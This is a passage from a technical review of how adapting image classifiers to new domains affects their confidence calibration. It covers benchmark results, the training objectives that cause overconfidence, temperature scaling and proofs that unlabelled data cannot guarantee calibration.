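The evidence here supports the first claim, that adaptation worsens calibration, well. For *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of test-time methods and measured the ECE of 12 adapted versions of CLIP's ResNet-50 model. On ten specialised datasets, including pets, cars and satellite images, plain CLIP averaged 55.8% accuracy and 5.7% ECE. All 12 adapted versions had higher accuracy and higher ECE on average.

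The increase in expected calibration error (ECE) varied widely, though. C-TPT, which was designed with calibration in mind, raised accuracy by 1.5 points and ECE by 0.9 points. TPS raised accuracy by only 1.0 point and ECE by 15.5 points. The most accurate method, ECALP, was also the worst calibrated, with an ECE of 32.2%, but calibration also differed between equally accurate methods. TDA and DMN both had an accuracy of 58.1%, with ECEs of 9.2% and 12.9%.

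*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on a stronger version of CLIP that uses a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network. These are the methods' averages over 11 datasets, before recalibration.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unadapted | 64.0% | 4.3% |
| TPT | 65.4% | 9.3% |
| TPS | 66.1% | 24.3% |
| TDA | 66.4% | 7.5% |
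| DPE | 69.9% | 17.2% |
| DLAE | 70.9% | 13.4% |

Again, every adapted model is more accurate and worse calibrated than plain CLIP. When the adapted models are compared in pairs, the more accurate model is better calibrated in five of the ten pairs.

Jiang and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates adaptation's effect on calibration from its effect on accuracy. They took ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they are difficult for image networks, and kept only the pictures whose predicted class did not change after adaptation. These made up 61% to 90% of the set, depending on the method. Accuracy on these pictures could not change, but average confidence rose by 9 to 30 points and ECE by 9 to 20 points. Calibration got much worse on these pictures, and this can't have been a side effect of higher accuracy.

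Adaptation can also improve both accuracy and calibration. Plain CLIP was underconfident on Caltech101, a set of object photographs. DPE raised its accuracy from 93.3% to 95.7%. It also made the model more confident, and because the extra confidence was justified, ECE fell from 5.1% to 1.7%. Jiang and colleagues report results for 75 combinations of five methods and 15 datasets. ECE rose in 62 of them and fell in 13, and accuracy rose in 12 of those 13. Softening every adapted model's probabilities, on the assumption that adaptation always causes overconfidence, would have made some of these models worse calibrated.

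A comparison in *A-TPT* (2025) suggests that much of the calibration error added by adaptation can be avoided without losing accuracy. TPT and C-TPT both adapt CLIP by adjusting the text that it compares with each picture. With one choice of starting text, TPT raised average accuracy over ten datasets from 61.2% to 64.5%, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 7.0% to 12.1%. C-TPT reached 64.8% accuracy with an ECE of 7.4%.

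### Detectors and pixel labels

An object detector draws boxes around things in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that researchers measure a detector's calibration by replacing accuracy in the ECE formula with precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are right. The calibration error can also vary across the image, and tends to be larger near the edges than in the middle.

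Mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, cannot reveal a calibration problem because, like AUC, it uses the confidences only for ranking. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) argue in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of detectors that move between domains, that matching the internal features of the two domains is not enough for success. Their definition of the task also includes a limit on ECE in the target domain. This is a proposal for how to judge detectors and does not provide evidence about how accuracy and calibration relate.

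There is little direct evidence on detectors. *Generalized Diffusion Detector* (2025) reports calibration errors of 8.5% and 8.7% on two sets of street scenes and 5.5% on clip art, all lower than those of Faster R-CNN, a standard detector. But it studies domain generalisation, which aims for a detector that works in new domains without having trained on them, so its results are only weak evidence of how adaptation affects calibration.

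*LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) covers adapted vision transformers in a task where the model must pick out targets. Several adapted versions had almost indistinguishable curves of detections against false alarms, but their calibration differed. ECE was 1.2% after the first stage of training and 0.3% after the second, which used deliberately selected examples. A version trained on randomly selected examples had an ECE of 1.5%. These gaps are small, and binning can distort an ECE by about as much. Still, they suggest that an extra stage of training can improve calibration with hardly any effect on detection.

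In semantic segmentation, the model labels every pixel of an image, for example as road or pedestrian. *DA-Cal* (2026) describes a method that calibrates the pseudo-labels such a model trains itself on. The model learns from calibrated probabilities as well as hard labels, so it can remain uncertain about a pixel. The method improved both calibration and segmentation accuracy on all the benchmarks tested, including a transfer from computer-generated street scenes to real ones. *DA-Cal* attributes this to the model being less likely to reinforce its own mistakes. If so, better calibration during training can increase accuracy.

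### How far the numbers can be compared

Three of these groups reported very different calibration errors, even though all three adapted a ResNet-50 with CDAN on Office-Home. Averaged over the 12 transfers, ECE before recalibration was 10.3% for Pampari and Ermon, 14.6% for Hu and colleagues and 27.9% for Wang and colleagues. The 17.6-point gap between the highest and lowest figures is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six methods that Hu and colleagues compared.

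Accuracy does not seem to explain why two studies report such different ECEs for CDAN on Office-Home. Hu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 50% and an ECE of 23% on three transfers to clip art. On two of those transfers, Wang and colleagues report accuracies of 49% and 54%, with ECEs of 40% and 36%. The groups divided the data differently and probably trained their models differently, and training details seem the likelier cause of such a large gap. Whatever the cause, an ECE reported for CDAN on Office-Home describes one group's trained models more than CDAN itself, so it is much safer to compare ECEs within a study than between studies.

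The ranking of models also depends on the measure. Nearly all of these results use top-label ECE, which another reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper criticised as too limited for problems with many classes. The reviewer asked whether other measures, such as the Brier score, would change the results. The paper's appendix shows that, on six of the Office-Home transfers before recalibration, MDD had a better ECE than MCD (22.7% against 28.4%) and a better Brier score (0.57 against 0.65), but a marginally worse log loss (2.57 against 2.54). Neither the Brier score nor log loss measures calibration alone.

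The evidence also comes almost entirely from a handful of image collections that researchers reuse. Wang and colleagues included one text dataset, Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Over 12 transfers between these product types, the average ECE before recalibration was 16.7%, so miscalibration in a new domain also occurs with text. But they give no accuracies for these transfers, so we can't tell whether the more accurate models were better or worse calibrated.

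## Why does adaptation distort confidence, and why does calibrating on source data not repair it?

Without target labels, engineers can adapt a model only by training it on its own predictions for target images. Several common training objectives improve whenever those predictions become more confident, even when they are wrong, so adaptation can raise confidence faster than accuracy.

### Entropy minimisation

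Entropy measures how spread out a list of probabilities is. For an image with class probabilities p₁ to p_K,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K).

H is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. Entropy minimisation adjusts the model to lower the average H over a batch of target images. The formula does not use labels, and Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIRA* that this training can reinforce wrong predictions.

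Suppose a two-class model gives class A a probability of 0.6 for an image that belongs to class B. Let d be A's raw score minus B's, so that A's probability is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). At p = 0.6, d is 0.41, and the slope of the entropy with respect to d, −d × p(1 − p), is −0.10. Training to minimize entropy moves d against the slope, so d grows. With a step size of 5 (large, to keep the example short), A's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.71, 0.86, 0.95 and 0.97 in four steps. The entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.12, while the log loss on this image rises from 0.92 to 3.6.

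If the image belonged to class A, the four steps would be the same, because their direction depends only on which class has the highest predicted probability. The log loss would then fall from 0.51 to 0.03.

Entropy minimisation can still improve accuracy, because each step changes weights that all images share. Hu and colleagues describe the usual assumption that predictions far from the boundary between classes are mostly right and that mistakes are concentrated near it. If this holds, training on images far from the boundary can move it and correct some of the mistakes nearby. But the model becomes more confident in its wrong predictions for images that stay on the wrong side.

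### Pseudo-labels

Self-training uses the ordinary log loss but treats the model's top prediction as the true label. The loss is −ln p, and its slope with respect to d is −(1 − p). For the same image, the slope is −0.40, four times as steep as the entropy's, and a single step of size 5 raises the model's confidence in its wrong prediction from 0.60 to 0.92.

The hard label causes this push because it gives class A a probability of 1. With a soft label of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the slope would be p − 0.6, which is zero at p = 0.6, so the prediction would not move. This is one reason to train on calibrated probabilities as well as hard labels, as *DA-Cal* does. Discarding low-confidence pseudo-labels helps only partly, because training still pushes confidence towards 1 on all the remaining labels, even if only 90% of them are right.

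Self-training does not always lead to poor calibration, though. ATDOC, the best calibrated of the six methods in the previous section, is a self-training method. It takes its pseudo-labels from an auxiliary classifier for the target domain, which may weaken the feedback from the model's own mistakes.

### Batch nuclear-norm maximisation

BNM, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2020, scores a whole batch at once. It arranges the predictions in a matrix with one row per image and one column per class, then trains the model to increase the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. These values measure how strongly the matrix stretches space in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The norm is large when the predictions are confident and differ from one another.

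| Probabilities for image 1 | Probabilities for image 2 | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1.02 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 1.20 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1.41 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2.00 |

When the two predictions mirror each other, as in the second and fourth rows, the norm is twice the confidence, so it keeps rising until the confidence reaches 1. The last two rows both have zero entropy, so entropy minimisation alone could put every image in the same class. BNM discourages this by favouring variety in the predicted classes. But if both images belong to class A, the score is still highest when one of them is confidently misclassified. The effect is milder in real batches, which are larger, but the objective still contains no information about each image's true class. This probably contributes to BNM's poor calibration in the earlier comparison.

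### Fewer errors and a higher log loss

Hu and colleagues plotted the target error and the target log loss while ATDOC adapted a model from art to clip art. Over roughly 10,000 training steps, the error fell and the log loss rose. (They rescaled the log loss to fit the plot, so the curve shows its direction but not its size.)

This can happen because log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a two-class model always has confidence 0.60 and is right on 60 of 100 images. Its average log loss is 0.67. After adaptation it is right on 70, but its confidence is always 0.97. Each right answer adds only 0.03 to the total and each wrong one adds 3.5, so the average log loss rises to 1.07. Lowering the confidence to 0.70 would reduce the average to 0.61, which is better than before adaptation. Temperature scaling could do that, but the engineers would need to know which temperature to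 use.

### A temperature fitted to the wrong accuracy

Hu and colleagues split the log loss into two parts to show what determines the best temperature T. If a is the model's accuracy,

log loss = a × (average loss on right answers) + (1 − a) × (average loss on wrong answers).

Lowering T sharpens the probabilities and reduces the first part, while raising it softens them and reduces the second. The more often a model is wrong, the higher its best T.

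A value of T fitted on source data is therefore wrong for the target domain if the model is more accurate on source data. In the first section's X-ray example, the best T was near 1 at 94% accuracy and near 2 at 74%. If those are the source and target accuracies, fitting on source data sets T near 1 and leaves the model far too confident on target images.

Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, tested this explanation. On Office-Home, models adapted with three different methods were all still more accurate on source images than on target images. For one of the methods, CDAN+E (a variant of CDAN), they fitted temperatures on source labels and then on target labels for nine transfers. The source-fitted temperature was too low in all nine, averaging 1.87, compared with 2.86 for the target-fitted temperature.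 For the transfer from art to clip art, the source-fitted temperature was 2.02 and the target-fitted temperature was 3.61.

The next table shows how this affected the calibration of the CDAN+E models, measured by adaptive ECE (ECE with equal-mass bins). VisDA is a transfer from computer-rendered objects to photographs.

| Dataset | No recalibration | Temperature from source labels | Temperature from target labels |
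|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 31.3% | 16.7% | 5.2% |
| Office-31 | 13.9% | 12.8% | 2.7% |
| DomainNet | 17.9% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| VisDA | 29.9% | 23.4% | 2.2% |

Source-fitted calibration removed almost half the calibration error on Office-Home, because these models were overconfident on source images too. But it left far more error than a temperature fitted on target labels, and sometimes it made the error worse. On Office-31's transfer from webcam pictures to Amazon product photos, it raised the error from 29.6% to 33.2%, probably because the model was so accurate on webcam pictures that the fitted temperature sharpened its probabilities.

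A more flexible correction does not help. Matrix scaling replaces the single temperature with a full linear transformation of the scores. When Penso and Goldberger fitted one on Office-Home's source labels, the error rose to 36.0%, higher than with no recalibration. The extra parameters can fit the source data more closely, but that does not correct the model's confidence on the target data.

Penso and Goldberger also tested the role of accuracy more directly, on the transfer from art to clip art. They multiplied the source accuracy in each confidence bin by a ratio R, then chose the temperature that best matched the model's confidence on target images to these reduced accuracies. As R fell towards the true ratio of target to source accuracy, the calibration error approached the level reached by calibrating with target labels. They conclude that source-fitted calibration fails mainly because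 accuracy differs between the two domains. Penso's thesis makes the same argument from the same measurements.

The conclusion seems right for these models, but it leaves out a step. If confidence dropped as much as accuracy, the temperature fitted on source data would still be about right. Confidence often does not drop, as with BNM on clip art in the previous section, because adaptation has trained the model to be confident on target images in particular. The explanation therefore needs both the training objectives and the accuracy gap.

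An estimate of accuracy on the target domain can therefore guide the repair described in a later section. Other researchers have tried to change the source data so that it overstates the model's performance less.

### Making the source data harder

*Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) proposes distorting the labelled source images before post-hoc calibration, meaning calibration after training. Each distortion has a random direction and size, and any standard calibration map is then fitted to the distorted set. The images keep their labels, but the model gets more of them wrong, so the fitted temperature should rise. On distorted versions of two photo collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this lowered the average ECE for every network tested. The test shifts were also artificial, which makes this an easier task than a move from paintings to clip art.

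*Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) tested two versions of the idea on real changes of domain as well. Both use the source validation set and five increasingly pixelated copies of it. Surrogate temperature scaling fits one temperature to all six sets together. Surrogate adaptive calibration fits a temperature to each set, then uses the one from the set where the model's average confidence is closest to its average confidence on the target images.

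The adaptive version worked well on an unadapted ImageNet model classifying sketches. It lowered ECE from 22.3% to 10.7%, while a source-fitted temperature lowered it to 16.1%. But on Office-Home, with models adapted by CDAN, its average ECE over 12 transfers was 14.3%, slightly worse than the 13.9% with either no recalibration or an ordinary source-fitted temperature. The simpler version, with all six sets together, reached 12.5%.

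In four of the 12 transfers, the adaptive method had exactly the same ECE as source-fitted calibration, so it had presumably chosen the undistorted set. Low confidence is a useful sign of a difficult domain in an unadapted model. Adaptation raises confidence on the target images, so a difficult domain can look as easy as the source, which may be why the method chose that set.

On VisDA, the simpler version gave very uneven results. It reduced ECE from 21.1% to 5.3% for a model adapted with DAN and from 18.4% to 9.0% for one adapted with CDAN, but only from 23.6% to 22.4% for one adapted with MCC. This may be because pixelation lowers accuracy by about as much as the real shift does for some models but not for others. Engineers cannot tell whether it does for their model without target labels.

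### Models that keep adapting during use

Test-time adaptation makes the problem harder because the model changes after every batch of images. A temperature that was right for the model earlier may be wrong after later updates, even if the images stay the same.

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, showed two ways this can happen. They first kept a model fixed while the images went through 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. ECE was about 20% on both the first and the last 1,000 images, but the reliability diagrams looked very different, so the same correction would not have suited both. They then used TENT, a standard method based on entropy minimisation, to adapt a model to images with one unchanging kind of noise. The model's calibration error tripled from start to finish as it grew more overconfident.

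TENT can still leave a model better calibrated than it would be without adaptation. Kim and colleagues compared TENT with no adaptation on CIFAR-100-C, a set of corrupted photographs in 100 classes. TENT raised accuracy from 53.6% to 67.8% while average confidence stayed at 75%, so ECE fell from 21.1% to 6.9%. On ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 classes, ECE fell from 15.4% to 4.8%. They reset the model after each kind of corruption, which limits how far overconfidence can build up. TENT also updates the network's normalisation to suit the new images, which probably raises accuracy quickly, while the entropy steps raise confidence more gradually.

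One of their experiments isolates the effect of stronger entropy training. Doubling TENT's entropy loss on ImageNet-C raised a ResNet-34's average confidence (from 40.5% to 43.9%) more than its accuracy (from 34.2% to 36.6%), and ECE rose from 6.4% to 7.3%. Another network, EfficientNet-B0, stayed underconfident throughout adaptation with TENT on foggy images, so the error is not always toward overconfidence.

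Nam and colleagues' method, SICL, replaces the model's confidence with a measure of style invariance, meaning how stable the prediction is when the image's style changes. It makes 20 variants of each image by adding random noise to the average and spread of each channel in the network's first layer, which mostly carry style, such as contrast. The initial confidence is the share of variants in which the prediction stays the same, so 18 out of 20 gives 0.9. SICL then makes variants that distort the content instead, and multiplies the confidence by the share of these in which the prediction changes, because a prediction that stays the same when the content is distorted was probably not based on that content. The method needs neither source data nor target labels and leaves the predictions unchanged.

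They report cumulative ECE, which is the average of the ECEs of the individual batches:

cumulative ECE = (ECE₁ + ECE₂ + … + ECE_n) / n, for n batches.

Computing ECE separately for each batch suits a model that changes over time, because overconfidence in one batch cannot cancel underconfidence in another. But chance inflates ECE on small samples such as these batches, so the per-batch figures are not comparable with an ordinary ECE.

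The table shows cumulative ECE averaged over several adaptation methods and three types of network. The kind of corruption stays the same in a steady stream and varies in a changing one.

| Stream and dataset | Source-fitted temperature | Best of the four rival methods | SICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, CIFAR-10-C | 21.9% | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| Steady, CIFAR-100-C | 13.8% | 12.8% | 6.8% |
| Steady, ImageNet-C | 17.4% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
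| Changing, CIFAR-10-C | 18.3% | 15.4% | 7.1% |
| Changing, CIFAR-100-C | 44.4% | 12.4% | 5.5% |
| Changing, ImageNet-C | 15.4% | 10.9% | 8.4% |

SICL had the lowest error in 63 of 72 settings. Nam and colleagues report an average improvement of 13 percentage points, but that is relative to the mean of four rival methods, and one of them, TransCal, did very badly, with errors of up to 48% in these averages. Against the best rival in each row, the improvement is between 2.5 and 8.3 points, which is still substantial. The comparison does not include models without recalibration, so it does not show how much of the damage from adaptation SICL repairs.

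**Perturbed classifiers.** Kim and colleagues' method, MIRA, changes the adaptation itself. For each batch, it adds random noise to the weights of the network's last layer to make 300 slightly different classifiers. It measures their disagreement by mutual information, which is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average of their entropies. If one classifier gives class A a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the mutual information is 0.37. If both give 0.5, the average is the same but the mutual information is zero, because the classifiers are uncertain but agree. MIRA still minimises entropy, but it gives less weight to images with high disagreement or low confidence. It also uses the average of the perturbed classifiers as its prediction, which lowers the confidence of unstable predictions.

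Adding MIRA to TENT reduced ordinary ECE from 6.9% to 4.5% on CIFAR-100-C and from 4.8% to 3.6% on ImageNet-C, with small gains in accuracy. ECE also fell by 0.2 to 3.8 points when Kim and colleagues added MIRA to three other adaptation methods. With a ResNet-34 on ImageNet-C, the perturbed classifiers alone reduced TENT's ECE from 6.4% to 4.4%, and adding the weighting made almost no further difference.

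MIRA's calibration also depends on a threshold that controls the amount of noise. Raising the threshold from 0.03 to 0.10 lowered ECE from 4.5% to 3.0% on CIFAR-100-C but increased it from 3.6% to 7.9% on ImageNet-C, which is worse than plain TENT. Choosing the best threshold for a new domain would require labels from that domain.

MIRA hardly helps once adaptation has gone badly wrong. In one test with a changing stream of images, TENT's accuracy fell to 15% while its average confidence was 97%, and MIRA only reduced the ECE from 82.0% to 81.3%. By then most of the model's confident predictions are wrong, so giving more weight to confident, stable predictions mostly reinforces mistakes.

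## What can accuracy and unlabelled data prove about calibration?

Engineers can always compute a model's average confidence in a new domain, because this takes only the inputs. Sometimes they also know its accuracy there, from a small labelled sample. Comparing the two can prove that the model is badly calibrated, but not that it is well calibrated, except in special cases such as a model whose confidence never varies.

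### A lower bound from two averages

Let r(c) be the share of right answers among predictions with confidence c. The calibration error is the average of |r(c) − c| over all predictions, which the ECE estimates with bins. Over all predictions, r(c) averages to the accuracy and c averages to the mean confidence, so r(c) − c averages to the difference between them. Positive and negative gaps can cancel in that average, but their absolute values cannot. Therefore

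calibration error ≥ |accuracy − mean confidence|.

Afrin and Shihab call this the mean-residual bound. The bound also follows from a proof by Kumar and colleagues that, with unlimited data, binning never overstates the true calibration error. If every prediction goes in a single bin, the binned error is the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

The two sides are equal when the model is overconfident at every confidence level, or underconfident at every one. This happened when TENT collapsed in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the ECE of 82.0% equalled the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The bound is looser when overconfidence at some levels partly cancels underconfidence at others, as it did for the 200 invented predictions in the section on measures.

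Medical statisticians also compare the average predicted risk with the share of patients who have the disease. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, call agreement between the two "mean calibration" and rank it the weakest of four levels. The second level also requires that the predicted risks are not generally too extreme or too moderate. The third, which is the standard used here, requires each predicted risk to match the observed frequency among patients given that risk. The fourth requires this match for every combination of patient characteristics, which they consider unattainable.

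A model that fails even the weakest level of calibration can select too many patients for treatment. Van Calster and colleagues describe two models of heart disease risk that researchers tested on 2 million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but the second overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, the first model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the second would select 206.

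### When a fall in accuracy is a warning

People often treat a fall in accuracy between two domains as a sign that calibration has failed. To see when this is justified, write a for accuracy and m for mean confidence, with s for source and t for target. The target difference splits into three parts:

a_t − m_t = (a_t − a_s) + (a_s − m_s) + (m_s − m_t).

The second and third parts can offset the first, but by no more than their own size. Afrin and Shihab therefore get

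target calibration error ≥ |a_t − a_s| − |m_t − m_s| − |a_s − m_s|,

or zero if the right side is negative. Suppose accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.70 while mean confidence falls only from 0.90 to 0.85. Accuracy has changed by 0.20 and confidence by 0.05, and the two matched in the source domain, so the target error is at least 0.15.

| What happens (invented cases) | Accuracy, source → target | Mean confidence, source → target | Bound from the accuracy gap | Bound from target averages |
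|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence falls too little | 0.90 → 0.70 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Confidence falls as far as accuracy | 0.90 → 0.70 | 0.90 → 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Model already overconfident at the source | 0.90 → 0.70 | 0.94 → 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy holds but confidence rises | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.98 | 0 | 0.08 |

The bound from the accuracy gap is never higher than the one from the target averages. Since it also needs the target accuracy and mean confidence, there is no reason to use it to measure calibration. It is useful for explaining that a fall in accuracy matters when confidence does not fall with it.

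A change in the disease rate can be just as misleading. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts blocked coronary arteries in patients with chest pain. Of the 5,677 patients in its development data, 31% had the disease, compared with 44% of 4,888 patients at a hospital in Innsbruck. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck, although someone who knew only these rates might expect it to underestimate risk there.

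Both bounds also require target labels, and a small sample adds uncertainty: with 100 labelled cases, an accuracy of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.09. (Afrin and Shihab turn the bound into a test that allows for such errors, which the section on language models covers.)

### Same accuracy, same scores, different calibration

A lower bound of zero does not limit how large the calibration error can be. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a model that gives half its answers a score of 1/4 and the other half a score of 3/4. In the source domain, each score equals the fraction of answers with that score that are right, so the model is calibrated, and its accuracy is 1/2.

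Suppose two target domains have the same confidence scores in the same proportions. Target A behaves like the source, but in target B the relationship between confidence and accuracy is reversed. The counts for 1,000 answers are as follows.

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers among 500 with score 1/4 | 125 | 375 |
| Right answers among 500 with score 3/4 | 375 | 125 |
| Accuracy | 1/2 | 1/2 |
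| Mean score | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 1/2 |

In B, both groups are off by 1/2, so the calibration error is 1/2. The accuracy gap is zero for both targets, so we cannot use it to tell whether the transfer was perfect or very poor.

Milder and perhaps more plausible changes than a complete reversal can also worsen calibration without changing accuracy. If the answers with score 3/4 are right 3/4 − d of the time and those with score 1/4 are right 1/4 + d of the time, accuracy stays at 1/2 and the calibration error is d. At d = 1/4, the scores no longer carry any information about which answers are right. This could easily happen if a model relied on a cue that is missing in the new domain.

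Accuracy becomes much more useful with an assumption about how errors vary with confidence. Penso and Goldberger assume that accuracy changes by the same proportion at every confidence level. When they supplied the true target accuracy for the CDAN+E models on Office-Home, their method reached an average adaptive ECE of 7.2%, not far above the 5.2% from a temperature fitted on target labels. The assumption was evidently close enough for those models. The assumption would fail completely in target B. Overall accuracy has not changed there, so the method would still put the accuracy of the two groups at 25% and 75%.

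Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, assumes instead that one number, κ, describes how the shift affects calibration across the whole target domain. Graph neural networks classify items that are linked to one another, such as papers that cite each other. In Bahi's simplified two-class model, a prediction with score t has confidence σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), but after the shift it is right with probability σ(κt). The accuracy then determines κ, and the best temperature is 1/κ.

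Suppose half the predictions have t = 1 and half have t = 3, so their confidences are 0.73 and 0.95. If 72% of all answers are right, κ must be 0.5. The two groups are then right 62% and 82% of the time, and a temperature of 2 corrects both. On five real graphs, Bahi found that a single temperature chosen with target labels restored calibration, but accuracy estimates made without labels were too unreliable to find that temperature.

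### Why unlabelled data cannot guarantee calibration

No procedure can guarantee calibration without target labels or an assumption about how labels depend on inputs. Afrin and Shihab's proof uses two versions of a target domain in which every case has the same input and the same score. Each answer has a 1/4 chance of being right in one version and a 3/4 chance in the other.

The source data and the unlabelled target data are the same in both versions, so any procedure must give the same probability q in both. Its calibration error is |q − 1/4| in one version and |q − 3/4| in the other. These errors add up to at least 1/2, so the larger is at least 1/4. The larger error is smallest at q = 1/2, where both errors are 1/4.

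The proof uses identical cases to keep it short, but the mean-residual bound extends it to any set of target inputs. Suppose every answer is right with probability 1/4 in one version and 3/4 in the other. A procedure's mean output, m, is the same in both, so its error is at least |m − 1/4| in one and |m − 3/4| in the other. The larger of these errors is again at least 1/4. With probabilities of 0 and 1 instead, the same argument raises this minimum to 1/2.

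More unlabelled data would not help, because the two versions would still look the same. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a similar result for prediction sets, which list several plausible labels instead of one. They stress that even perfect knowledge of the target inputs would not determine which labels belong to them.

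Knowing the target accuracy would get around the impossibility result, but the resulting confidences may not be useful. Someone who knows that 70% of the answers are right can give every answer a confidence of 0.70, which produces the calibrated but unhelpful model A from the section on measures. Han and colleagues point out that prediction sets have a similar trivial solution, because a set that lists every label always contains the right one.

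The result concerns guarantees over every possible target domain, so it does not show that a particular method will fail on a particular pair of hospitals. Han and colleagues say the same of their own result. A method can work well when its assumptions about the shift are roughly true, but unlabelled data alone cannot confirm those assumptions.

### One set of images, two explanations

Estimating accuracy without labels has the same difficulty. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy can be worked out only if the available data and assumptions determine the probability of each label given the input. Those probabilities would also be enough to build the best possible classifier. Assuming either covariate shift or label shift determines them, but the same data can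 fit both assumptions and lead to different answers under each.

An invented example, adapted from Garg and colleagues, shows how. At the first hospital, half of 1,000 patients are ill. X-rays are cloudy for 450 of the 500 ill patients and 150 of the 500 healthy ones. A classifier answers "ill" for cloudy X-rays with confidence 0.75, because 450 of the 600 patients with cloudy X-rays are ill. It answers "healthy" for clear X-rays with confidence 0.875, because 350 of the 400 patients with clear X-rays are healthy. The classifier is calibrated, and its accuracy is 80%.

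The second hospital has 1,000 unlabelled X-rays, 360 cloudy and 640 clear. Under covariate shift, the chance of illness for each kind of X-ray is unchanged. Under label shift, the share of cloudy X-rays among the ill and among the healthy is unchanged. In that case, only a disease rate of 10% would produce 360 cloudy X-rays.

| At the second hospital | If it is covariate shift | If it is label shift |
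|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 350 | 100 |
| Right answers among 360 cloudy X-rays | 270 (75%) | 90 (25%) |
| Right answers among 640 clear X-rays | 560 (87.5%) | 630 (98.4%) |
| Accuracy | 83% | 72% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.25 |

The mean confidence is 0.83 in both columns. Under label shift, the mean-residual bound is only 0.11, because overconfidence on cloudy X-rays partly cancels underconfidence on clear ones. Penso and Goldberger's assumption would also fail, because accuracy falls by a tenth overall, from 80% to 72%, but by two-thirds on cloudy X-rays.

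A doctor might know from other records that the disease rate in the second hospital is nearer 10% than 35%. That would be enough to decide between these two explanations, which extra unlabelled X-rays could not do, however many there were.

Garg and colleagues conclude that every method of estimating accuracy, including their own, depends on some assumption about the shift. Estimating calibration also requires such an assumption. Popordanoska and colleagues can estimate calibration error without target labels because they assume label shift and that every class in the target domain also occurs in the source domain. Under covariate shift, engineers can reweight the source data instead, as the next section explains.

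### Using a second model that is already calibrated

Outside knowledge can be about a second model instead of the type of shift. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a strong but miscalibrated model alongside a weaker, calibrated one. If their outputs on unlabelled cases show that the two models cannot both be calibrated, there is a correction that is guaranteed to improve the strong model's score. If both could be calibrated, no correction has that guarantee.

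In one example, the strong model predicts whether an investment will double in value. It gives a probability of 10% for half the cases and 70% for the other half, which averages 40%. The weaker model always gives 50% and is calibrated, so half of the investments must double. The strong model's average is therefore 10 percentage points too low, and by the mean-residual bound its calibration error is at least 0.10.

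For the Brier score, Kong and colleagues' method makes the smallest change that brings the average forecast to 50%, here by raising the forecasts from 10% and 70% to 20% and 80%. This lowers the Brier score by 0.01 whatever the true chances in the two groups, as long as they average 50%. The calibration error, however, is not guaranteed to fall. If half of the investments in each group double, the old forecasts are off by 0.40 and 0.20 and the new ones by 0.30 each, so the average error stays at 0.30.

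Kong and colleagues tried the method on language models that answer multiple-choice questions. They used each model's pretrained version as the calibrated reference for its instruction-tuned version. For LLaMA-3.1-8B on one benchmark, ECE fell from 25.3% to 13.4%.

This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the reference's calibration is extra information about the target labels. The reference must be calibrated in the target domain, so knowing that it is calibrated in the source domain is not enough. Kong and colleagues suggest relying on prior knowledge or checking candidate references on a small labelled sample.

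### When a shift leaves calibration intact

Under covariate shift, calibration can survive even a large change in the inputs. Dong and colleagues worked out exactly when it does. Among inputs with confidence c, the share of right answers is the average of each input's own chance of a right answer:

P(right | confidence = c) = average of P(right | x) over inputs x with confidence c.

Under covariate shift, a fixed model's chance of being right on a given input, P(right | x), stays the same. Its accuracy at a given confidence is the average of P(right | x) over the inputs that receive that confidence, so it can change only if the mix of those inputs changes. Calibration therefore carries over exactly when this average is the same in both domains at every confidence. Dong and colleagues call this the expectation consistency condition. For canonical calibration, the condition applies to inputs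 with the same full list of predicted probabilities and requires the average chance of each class to be the same in both domains.

The blurred X-rays in the first section break this condition, because they made up half of the images with confidence 0.80 at the first hospital but 90% of such images at the second. If they had still made up half, the average chance of a right answer for these images would have stayed at 0.80, however different the rest of the second hospital's images were.

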